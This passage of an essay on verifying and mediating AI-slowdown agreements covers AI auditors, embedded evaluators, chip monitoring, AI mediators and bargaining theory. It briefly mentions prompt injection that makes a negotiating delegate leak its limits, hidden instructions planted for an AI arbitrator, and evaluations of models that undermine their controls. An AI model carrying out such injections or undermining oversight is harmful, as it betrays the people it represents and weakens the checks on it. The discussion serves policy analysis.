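4. It answers the agreed questions and lists anything it couldn't check. A and B receive the same report, so the result is common knowledge between them.
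5. The operators erase A's data and everything the auditor wrote down while reading it. B then goes through the same process.

Restricting the answers limits what can leak. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, so they can reveal only a tiny part of what is in a company's files. But if B could pick each question after hearing the last answer, it could ask whether A's largest training run was above one size, then another, and place the run's size in one of 1,024 narrow ranges. The parties therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often they ask. These limits won't help outsiders if the companies are using the auditor to police a price-fixing deal.

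Cryptographers have other ways to prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, but these work best when the fact is mathematically precise, such as one number being below another. It is harder to express "nobody on the research staff got around the waiting period" in a form they can prove. In 2025 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed using a capable AI model as the trusted third party for problems that cryptography can't yet handle. Their "Trusted Capable Model Environment" restricts the model's inputs and outputs, sets explicit rules for which information may reach whom, and makes the model stateless, so it keeps nothing between sessions.

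Secured hardware can enforce part of this. Some processors keep data encrypted while they work on it and can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program they are running. A and B can each check that it is the program they approved. A match is good evidence that nobody has swapped the auditor for another program, but it is no evidence that the auditor has good judgment. A and B also have to trust the company that made the processor, which could be difficult for an American and a Chinese developer.

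### When the alarm is false

When cheating is rare, an alarm from an auditor that is right 99 percent of the time may not be enough to convict a party. Suppose the auditor carries out 1,000 inspections and 1 percent of the parties are cheating. On average, it catches 9.9 of the 10 cheaters and wrongly accuses 9.9 of the 990 honest parties, so half of its alarms are false.

The proportion depends heavily on how common cheating is:

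| Parties that cheat | True alarms per 1,000 inspections | False alarms per 1,000 inspections | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 91% |

When an agreement works well, few companies cheat, so any given alarm is more likely to be false. This is a problem for the strategy of slowing down until the first breach and then racing forever. An honest company that faces a monthly inspection with a 1 percent rate of false alarms has a 45 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm within five years. Under that strategy, the agreement would have close to even odds of collapsing even though nobody had cheated.

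False alarms weaken deterrence too, because honest parties also risk punishment. If f is the chance of a false alarm and every alarm leads to the penalty, cheating raises the chance of punishment by only d − f, so the condition becomes (d − f)L ≥ g. With a gain of 1, a loss of 4 and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, inspectors need a 30 percent chance of catching a cheater instead of 25 percent.

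A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the example with 1 percent cheating, a second auditor with the same accuracy would confirm 9.8 of the true alarms and only 0.1 of the false ones, so 99 percent of confirmed alarms would be right. Two copies of the same model would not be independent enough. Human inspectors should probably follow up an AI auditor's alarm with a visit before anyone is penalized.

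### Evaluators inside the companies

Human inspectors already work inside AI companies. In Amodei's pacing plan, these embedded evaluators check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why they need to work inside the company. Outsiders used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. The behavior behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

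Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment, workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. It can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls within them.

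Three weeks later, METR published two reports that show how this works in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Public disagreement like this makes an inspector more believable, because a rival learns little from an inspector who always agrees with the party being inspected.

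The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which is close to what a pacing agreement would need to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

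Confidential monitoring is likely to involve redactions, which leave a rival relying on the inspector's judgment. That is harder to do when the question is vague. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. A confidential inspector is much better suited to checking whether anyone used a new model for research during a 60-day wait than to judging how fast research is going overall.

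OpenAI has allowed less. In September it published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before the findings came out, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on November 16, named four organizations:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the terms.
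- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well the company's own tests detect behavior such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

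Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's team hears from an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

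Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This right is very useful to rivals because it lets them tell whether an inspector found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

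METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could apply the same test to the same promise at two competing companies. The companies have not yet made a joint promise for it to check. METR's assignments from OpenAI are about whether the company's models misbehave, not how fast it is developing them.

Some critics doubt that such evaluators can check AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert at the University of Wyoming, thinks the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions.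 Her view appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Bank supervisors, however, can order a bank to stop a line of business or replace its managers.

The lack of legal powers, like Karpf's objection to the comparison with banks, matters less to a rival that only wants to know whether Anthropic is keeping its word. Such a rival needs METR to be honest and to see enough, and it would notice if Anthropic threw the evaluators out. Closeness is a problem either way, because inspectors can come to see things as the inspected company does, which is called capture. Government employment doesn't remove this problem. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June the auditors who work for the US Congress again criticized the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, for not requiring case managers on its supervisory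 teams to rotate.

Evaluators could also rotate, and companies could pay into a common fund that assigns them, so that no evaluator depends on pleasing one client. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### What missile inspectors achieved

A nonprofit is unlikely to be allowed to place staff in both American and Chinese laboratories, so an agreement between states would need verification closer to that used in arms control. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each country declared how many it had and where they were. Inspectors visited the declared sites to check the numbers, watched crews destroy the missiles, and kept the right to return at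 short notice. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

The treaty also had to keep some information confidential. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors lived beside the factory for nearly 13 years and checked shipments large enough to contain a banned missile. Their imaging system could tell the two types apart without revealing the design of the permitted one.

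This worked under favorable conditions. The missiles were large, few factories made them, and each country had satellites to check the other's declarations. The treaty banned the whole category, so finding a single missile after the deadline would have proved a breach, whereas a limit of 500 would have required inspectors to count them all. Inspections also depended on a political change, because Soviet leaders had long treated inspections on their territory as a cover for spying, until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them.

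Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, based on its own intelligence. Russia denied it, years of talks failed to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019. A five-year delay between accusation and response would be far too long for AI, where a lead of a few months could be decisive.

### Counting chips

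Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized, expensive chips, which makes them the closest thing in AI to missiles. Few companies can make the chips, and the data centers that house them use a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts a treaty that relies on these facts. The institute is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence built with current methods likely to cause human extinction. The treaty goes much further than pacing and would halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

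The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the ban would allow.

Checking compliance involves three tasks. Governments first find the existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to suspicious sites). They then track new chips from the factory so that none disappear. Finally, inspectors monitor what the chips do, starting with whether they are running existing models or training new ones. This would probably require continuous physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later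 replace some visits.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The cap is so low because a banned training run would then take unmonitored owners years, though they could still do small experiments. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would need roughly two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and roughly four years to reach 10²⁴.

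That margin shrinks as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence or endangers the verification system. This is the hardest part of the plan to verify, because ideas have no supply chain or electricity use to monitor. Inspectors would depend on interviews, documents and whistleblowers. A government could also abuse the power to decide which research is too dangerous.

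The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check the other. This suits countries that don't trust each other, since neither has to rely on a joint inspector. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that progress in AI could weaken it. AI has advanced a great deal since they first published the plan in late 2025. They also think the political will doesn't exist, and they accept that the plan would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information.

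Chip monitoring is less suited to the waiting period that Amodei wants. A data center where AI agents do research for their own developer may look much like one where they answer customers, since both run an existing model. Inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on, so even a treaty that tracked every chip would need confidential monitoring inside the companies.

### Whose auditor, and what happens after a breach

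A company may not trust an AI system that its rival made to do that monitoring. Each company could choose one AI auditor, with both auditors checking both companies and an alarm from either leading to an investigation. This protects against an auditor that covers up for its maker, but it also causes more false alarms. If two independent auditors each wrongly accuse 1 percent of honest parties, together they would accuse about 2 percent.

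If the auditor were a model whose weights anyone can download, both sides could run their own tests on the same model. But researchers can't yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden bias, so the parties would have to base their trust mainly on how the auditor performs. They could estimate d and f by building realistic practice records, hiding violations in some of them, and counting how many the auditor finds and how often it accuses an innocent company. The estimates would be too optimistic if real cheaters were more inventive than the people who wrote the tests.

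Even a perfect auditor can check only the records it receives. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations at declared sites but only 10 percent at undeclared ones. A party that can choose where to cheat would choose an undeclared site, so deterring it requires a loss ten times as large as the gain. Raising the detection rate at declared sites from 90 to 99 percent would not change that requirement. In that situation, money is better spent on chip records, satellites and protection for whistleblowers, which can help reveal undeclared sites, than on a better auditor.

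Someone also has to penalize violations. A government can fine a company, suspend its access to chips or forbid a release, so companies in one country could make an agreement that their government enforces. No higher authority could enforce an agreement between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues suggest sanctions as one way of bringing reluctant countries into the agreement, but if one of the two leading powers cheated, the other's main response might be to start racing too. That would deter a government that fears a race, but not one that expects to win it.

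Racing forever after one breach is also a poor response to an alarm that might be false. A milder rule could require human inspectors to investigate an alarm within days. If they confirmed a breach, the other parties could do as much extra training as the cheater had done. The cheater would then lose most of its lead, and the agreement could survive. The parties would have to agree on this rule before the first alarm, while none of them knew who would be accused.

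## AI as mediator and negotiator

Inspectors can check a promise only after the parties agree on one, and the companies that endorsed pacing have not yet done so. AI could help them by finding wording that a large group supports, brokering bargains between parties who hide how much they would concede, or settling disputes about what a bargain means. Researchers have mostly tested AI on finding shared wording, but rival developers mainly need help with bargaining.

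### Wording that a group can support

The best-studied AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Researchers at Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried it on small groups in the United Kingdom, usually of five people, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members of a group never talk to one another. The machine deals with each of them privately:

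1. Each person writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The machine treats these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and keeps the winner.
4. After four such elections, the people themselves rank the four winners.
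5. Each person criticizes the top statement. The machine uses the criticisms to write new statements, and the group votes again.

Working through one question with the system takes about 15 minutes. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) emphasizes that the system relies heavily on voting. Similarly, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that people endorsed.

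The experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each as the mediator, who received some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Professional mediators might have done better, especially if the comparison had let them revise their statements after hearing criticism. The machine's clearer advantage was speed, since it took seconds and the humans took minutes.

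Mediation also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Average agreement rose by about 8 points. It didn't change in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views can't explain the increase. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator had written the winning statement. The benefit therefore seems to come from private mediation itself, which AI makes faster and cheaper.

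In divided groups, the system's first statement gave minority opinions a weight of 29 percent, equal to the minority's average share of members. The revised statement gave them 36 percent. Even so, people's own views moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

Most participants came from an online research platform, but the results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity and other respects. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change.

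The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and it relies on people writing what they really think. The participants had little reason not to, because nothing depended on their statements. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used real stakes. Its 879 participants, in groups of three, used five-minute text chats to discuss how to divide $7,200 among charities. In the larger of the paper's two studies, each group held some discussions with an AI facilitator and one without.

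The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but it had little room to, since a typical group's agreement score was already about 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. People still preferred having it, often because they felt it included everyone, although it did not even out how much each person spoke. It also changed how groups divided the money, lowering one charity's share by up to 5.5 percentage points. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators kept repeating unusual proposals, which made those proposals look more official.

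This study tested a live chat assistant, not private drafting and voting, so it doesn't refute the earlier results. But it gives rivals reason to be cautious, because people trusted the process more in the same conditions in which the AI shifted their decisions.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. People who do take part still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to save them this effort by having AI representatives deliberate for them.

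*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the hardest field test, held between April and July 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues and then a joint one. They answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers.

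The organizers then used bridging, which means selecting content rated helpful by people who usually disagree. One of their methods scored each answer by its support in whichever group liked it least, so a larger group couldn't outvote a smaller one. An answer with 95 percent support on one side and 40 percent on the other would score 40, while an answer with 70 percent on both would score 70. Language models condensed the best answers into statements, human experts reviewed them, and the participants voted. Every final statement, including joint demands to world leaders, had at least 84 percent support on each side.

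That is an impressive result in the middle of a war. But peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for agreement, and nobody ran the same process without AI for comparison. The participants also had no power to carry out their demands.

Some critics object to aiming for consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organized around consensus, and that optimizing for it may conflict with people's autonomy. AI companies have a more practical reason to worry, because the easiest statement to endorse is often one that commits nobody to anything. They agreed on the White House accord without help from AI, so a mediator may add little if it only helps them agree on weak commitments.

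### What Polis changed in Taiwan

Taiwan has tried to turn this kind of agreement into law. In 2015 volunteer programmers built vTaiwan, a consultation process that uses an online tool called Polis. People post short comments and vote on other people's, but they can't reply, which discourages trolling. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which comments have support in every group.

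An early topic was Uber, which had angered taxi drivers. More than 4,500 people voted on 145 opinions, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes how the participants split into a pro-Uber camp and an anti-Uber camp about twice as large. Each camp then tried to write comments that would win over the other. They ended up with seven recommendations that nearly everyone supported, such as registering private passenger vehicles. Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's digital minister, took the recommendations into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted similar rules.

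The settlement didn't last. In December 2016 the legislature raised the fines on Uber drivers to what the company called the largest in the world, and Uber complained that nobody had consulted it (Fortune, 2016). AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020) describes what followed. In 2017 the transport ministry let Uber operate through rental-car companies. Two years later, under pressure from the taxi industry and with a close election coming, it adopted an "Uber clause" that required rental cars to charge by the hour or day. Uber had to join the government's taxi program, and its fares became almost the same as ordinary taxi fares.

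In the spring of 2016, about 450 people took a few weeks to settle a question about online alcohol sales that had been stuck for years. The government sent a bill to parliament, but it never became law because a new administration took office and withdrew all pending bills. Another consultation led to an act that lets companies test financial technology under lighter rules.

By August 2018, vTaiwan's website listed 26 cases and reported that 80 percent had led to "decisive government action". The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, a favorable account by the makers of Polis, stresses that officials responsible for a topic have to take part. But they don't have to follow the result, and the government can refuse to discuss a topic. Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create the process, as saying it had played no part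 in any major decision since 2018.

Polis helped people find out what they agreed on, but it didn't stop the taxi industry from seeking better terms afterward. An agreement among AI companies would be just as fragile if one of them expected to do better later by lobbying a government.

### Sending an AI to negotiate

Rival developers have to decide who gives up what, and each has a reason to hide what terms it would accept. One proposal is for each to negotiate through an AI delegate. A company would tell its delegate what to seek, which limits not to cross and what it may reveal. The delegates would exchange offers through a neutral system, which could also use both sides' confidential information to suggest packages of terms. The delegates could compare thousands of packages overnight before bringing a proposal back to the people they represent, who would accept it, reject it or give new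 instructions.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in 2025 in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other in more than 180,000 negotiations. Agents with a warm manner reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied. But in the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant agents got more. An agent that gets the most from each deal may therefore reach fewer deals.

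Some tactics in the competition, such as prompt injection, had no human equivalent. Prompt injection is text written to make the opposing model follow the attacker's instructions, and it could make a delegate reveal its limit. Companies would therefore need to secure their delegates before trusting them with secrets.

Models also differ in negotiating skill. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI buyers and sellers haggle over consumer products. Some models got much better deals for their users than others, and some made expensive mistakes, such as spending more than the user could afford. This is awkward for AI companies, since the one with the best model would probably also have the best negotiator.

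Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people would bargain their way to an efficient outcome. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could bring markets closer to this by making it much cheaper to search, communicate and write contracts. They also expect new problems. For example, if sending an offer costs nothing, agents may send people more offers than they can consider. They treat the overall effect as an open question.

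### Why some good deals still fail

Two parties can miss good deals even when talking takes no time or effort. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that if they hide their limits and can't be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, they will miss some good deals however they negotiate, unless an outsider puts in money.

In the licensing example, B would accept no less than $40 million and A would pay no more than $60 million. Suppose that, as far as anyone else knows, each limit could be anywhere between 0 and $100 million, with every value equally likely. A's limit is then above B's half the time. If the companies made every worthwhile deal, the average gain would be about $16.7 million, counting cases with no deal as zero.

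They could try telling a mediator their limits and splitting the difference. But if B is honest, A does best to report only two-thirds of its true limit. With a limit of $60 million, A gains $9 million on average by being honest and $12 million by reporting $40 million. B has a similar reason to exaggerate. In the equilibrium that produces the largest gains, A offers two-thirds of its limit plus $8.3 million, and B asks for two-thirds of its limit plus $25 million. They reach a deal only if

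A's limit − B's limit ≥ $25 million.

A offers $48.3 million and B asks for $51.7 million, so they lose a deal that would have made them $20 million better off in total.

Let d be the difference between the limits, as a fraction of $100 million. Larger differences are less likely, in proportion to 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can do better in this case.

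| | If every worthwhile deal happened | Under the best achievable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 50% | 28% |
| Average gain | $16.7 million | $14.1 million |

The companies lose 44 percent of the worthwhile deals but only 16 percent of the possible gains, because the lost deals are the ones with the smallest gains. The exact figures assume that all limits are equally likely.

An outsider could save these deals by subsidizing them. To make honesty each company's best strategy, the outsider would have to ensure that each received the full gain from the deal. Together the companies would receive twice what the deal created, and the outsider would have to pay the difference. In this example, that would cost $16.7 million on average, as much as all the deals are worth.

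Easier communication can't prevent this loss, because the loss arises from what companies gain by exaggerating. Extra rounds don't help either. For any negotiating procedure, economists can construct a simpler one with the same results, in which each company reports its limit once, a fixed formula sets the outcome, and honesty is each company's best strategy. The theorem shows that the simpler procedure can't fully succeed, so the original can't either, however many rounds it has.

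An AI mediator could still be useful, because splitting the difference also has much worse equilibria, in which both sides hold out for extreme prices, and a mediator might steer them to a better one. In this example, that could raise the gains to 84 percent of what is possible, but not to 100.

### Ways around the theorem

The theorem assumes that both sides exaggerate as skillfully as possible, but people often don't. In experiments that Kathleen Valley and colleagues published in 2002, buyers and sellers who could talk before bidding captured more of the gains than the theory predicts. An AI delegate that works only for its user's benefit could calculate exactly how much to exaggerate, so two such delegates might capture less of the gains than people do, closer to what the theorem predicts.

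Repeated dealings discourage lying if a lie eventually comes to light and the liar loses later deals because of it. But companies seldom reveal the worst terms they would have accepted in a negotiation, so others may never discover the lie. And a developer that expects to reach superintelligence first may not care about later deals.

The case for negotiating more issues together is stronger. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that the loss shrinks toward zero as parties link many similar but independent decisions. Suppose A and B are negotiating 100 licenses, and everyone knows that about a quarter of B's limits are above $75 million. The mediator can then let B report a limit that high only 25 times. Exaggerating about one license uses up a claim that B may need for another, so B does best to save its high claims for the licenses it values most.

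A pacing agreement doesn't fit this theorem well. It covers a few large issues, such as the length of a waiting period and the size of a training run, and a company's position on all of them may depend on the same secret, its own estimate of how close it is to a breakthrough.

Companies could still trade one issue for another. If company A cares mostly about the length of the wait and company B about who inspects, each can concede the issue it cares less about. An AI could find such trades quickly, although each side would have some reason to exaggerate how much it is giving up.

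The loss disappears when both sides are sure that a deal is possible. If everyone knows that B's limit is below $45 million and A's is above $55 million, a mediator can propose $50 million and both will accept without revealing anything more. Trusted forecasts of the danger could similarly convince both developers that some form of joint restraint is better for each of them than racing.

A confidential auditor could also check what each party says about its limits. If party A says that a 60-day wait would cost it $2 billion, the auditor could compare that figure with A's internal forecasts and report only whether it is reasonable. This would make exaggeration harder, unless A prepared false forecasts for the auditor.

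### Settling disputes

Even a good agreement leaves some terms unclear. Amodei's proposed waiting period applies to a "significantly better" model, and companies could easily disagree about whether a new version qualifies. They could name an arbitrator in advance, but arbitration is slow and expensive. If a broken promise does $200,000 of damage and arbitration costs the injured party $300,000, nobody will bring the case and the promise is worth little. If an arbitrator charged $5,000 instead, many more promises would be worth writing down.

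The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews its work before the decision takes effect.

Parties to an agreement can test an AI arbitrator before signing, which they can't do with a human one. Two AI companies could write a hundred imaginary cases, such as one about a model that is much better at coding but no better at research, and see how the arbitrator rules on each. If they disliked the rulings, they could reword the agreement. But a company with a copy of the arbitrator could also keep testing it secretly until the company found a version of its own model that just escaped the rule. It might also hide instructions to the arbitrator in the documents it submitted. For disputes that could affect who leads in AI, the parties would probably want a right of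 appeal to humans.

### Rivals who gain from delay or deceit

One of the more speculative ideas in Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper is that states could use an AI mediator to negotiate the text of an agreement, perhaps only in the early stages. They add that strategic participants could skew the result, and that some might learn to manipulate the system by using it repeatedly. An AI company would be better able to manipulate it than a citizen on a panel, and would have more to gain.

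How easily a party can cheat depends on how the mediator combines the parties' stated preferences. Suppose five companies want waiting periods of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90 days. If the mediator proposes the average, 58 days, the company that wants 20 can lower it to 54 by claiming to want no waiting period. If the mediator proposes the median, 60 days, that company gains nothing by exaggerating. This protection works for a single number but not for agreements in general. When there are three or more options and people may rank them in any order, any voting rule that allows every option to win will sometimes reward a dishonest vote, unless one voter always decides the outcome.

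A company can also walk away from negotiations. A pact to slow AI development may fail if one leading developer stays out, whereas a public consultation can succeed with 84 percent support.

Delay is a further problem because a developer, unlike citizens on a panel, can gain from dragging out the discussion by training its next model in the meantime. AI mediation would make stalling more obvious, since nobody could blame a three-week gap on the drafting, but boards and governments would still need time to approve the terms. A better protection is for the parties to slow AI development from the first day of talks until the talks end. A developer that wanted the delay would refuse, and its refusal would be useful evidence of its intentions.

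An AI mediator that handles competitors' confidential information could raise antitrust problems. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents. Prosecutors might object on similar grounds to a system that used rival AI companies' private limits to suggest how much they should all slow down, unless the government had approved it.

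The closest precedent for AI mediation between states may be Camp David, where President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel in September 1978. Anwar Sadat and Menachem Begin got on so badly that Carter mostly kept them apart. His team wrote a single text, collected each side's objections and revised it, producing 23 drafts in 13 days. The Habermas Machine works in much the same way and could write 23 drafts in minutes. But Carter could also offer money, and the United States gave the two countries billions of dollars in aid after they signed a peace treaty in 1979. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem suggests that a deal may need this kind of outside subsidy, which an AI mediator could offer only if a government provided the money.

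Setting the alert thresholds for the US-China incident channel would be a good first use for an AI mediator. Neither country gains much by delaying the thresholds or lying about what it wants, and both could check a draft against past incidents. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be far harder to mediate, because each country would want to hide how close it was to a breakthrough and could gain an advantage during the talks.

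## How newspapers, broadcasting and the internet have affected trust

An agreement to slow AI development would need public support, but few voters would read an inspector's report. Most would hear about it from politicians, companies and journalists, whom many voters distrust. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) found that 20 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, 14 percent in television news and 9 percent in Congress.

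Many people would also judge the report by who was in power when it came out. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent.

The steepest decline in Americans' trust in their government came before cable news and the web, and some media have lowered trust by telling the truth. These are reasons to be cautious about blaming the media for figures like these, and about hoping that new technology can restore trust.

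### What trust surveys ask

Since 1958, pollsters have asked Americans how often they can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that 17 percent answered "just about always" or "most of the time" in September 2025. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a year later, 42 percent told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in people who hold or seek public office. The questions ask about slightly different things, but much of the gap probably comes from the answer choices, since it is easier to admit to "a fair amount" of trust than to trust someone "most of the time".

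Survey results on trust in other people are just as sensitive to wording. Respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, choose between saying that most people can be trusted and that you can't be too careful. *Americans’ Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that 34 percent chose trust in 2018, and that a Pew poll in 2023–24 got the same result. But 51 percent expressed trust in a Marquette University poll in November 2025, according to the Badger Institute. The alternative answer in that poll was that most people cannot be trusted, which is a harsher judgment of others than saying you can't be too careful.

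A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how trusting a country is. Changes in the answers to the same question are more informative, and so are links between the answers and behavior. Silver and colleagues found that 78 percent of people who trust others said they would save water or electricity if officials asked them to, compared with 64 percent of those who don't trust others. Emergencies require this kind of cooperation, although people who say they would cooperate may not follow through.

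### Where trust fell, held and rose

Americans' trust in their federal government peaked at 77 percent in 1964. By the end of 1974, after the Watergate scandal and the escalation of the Vietnam War, it had fallen to 36 percent. It partly recovered in the mid-1980s and again in the late 1990s, and reached 60 percent in a Gallup poll shortly after the September 11 attacks. It then fell during the Iraq War and the financial crisis, and has not risen much above 30 percent since 2007. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Gallup's measures of trust in the government's handling of domestic and foreign problems, and in each of its three branches, were at record lows.

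Other institutions have had very different histories. These are the percentages of Americans who told Gallup they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in each:

| Institution | 1998 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small business | 57% | 67% |
| The military | 64% | 61% |
| The police | 58% | 45% |
| Organized religion | 59% | 33% |
| The medical system | 40% | 28% |
| The Supreme Court | 50% | 27% |
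| Organized labor | 26% | 26% |
| Newspapers | 33% | 17% |
| Television news | 34% | 14% |
| Congress | 28% | 9% |

Comparing only two years hides large swings in between. Confidence in the military reached 82 percent in 2003. Confidence in the medical system rose to 51 percent in the first months of the pandemic, then fell by almost half.

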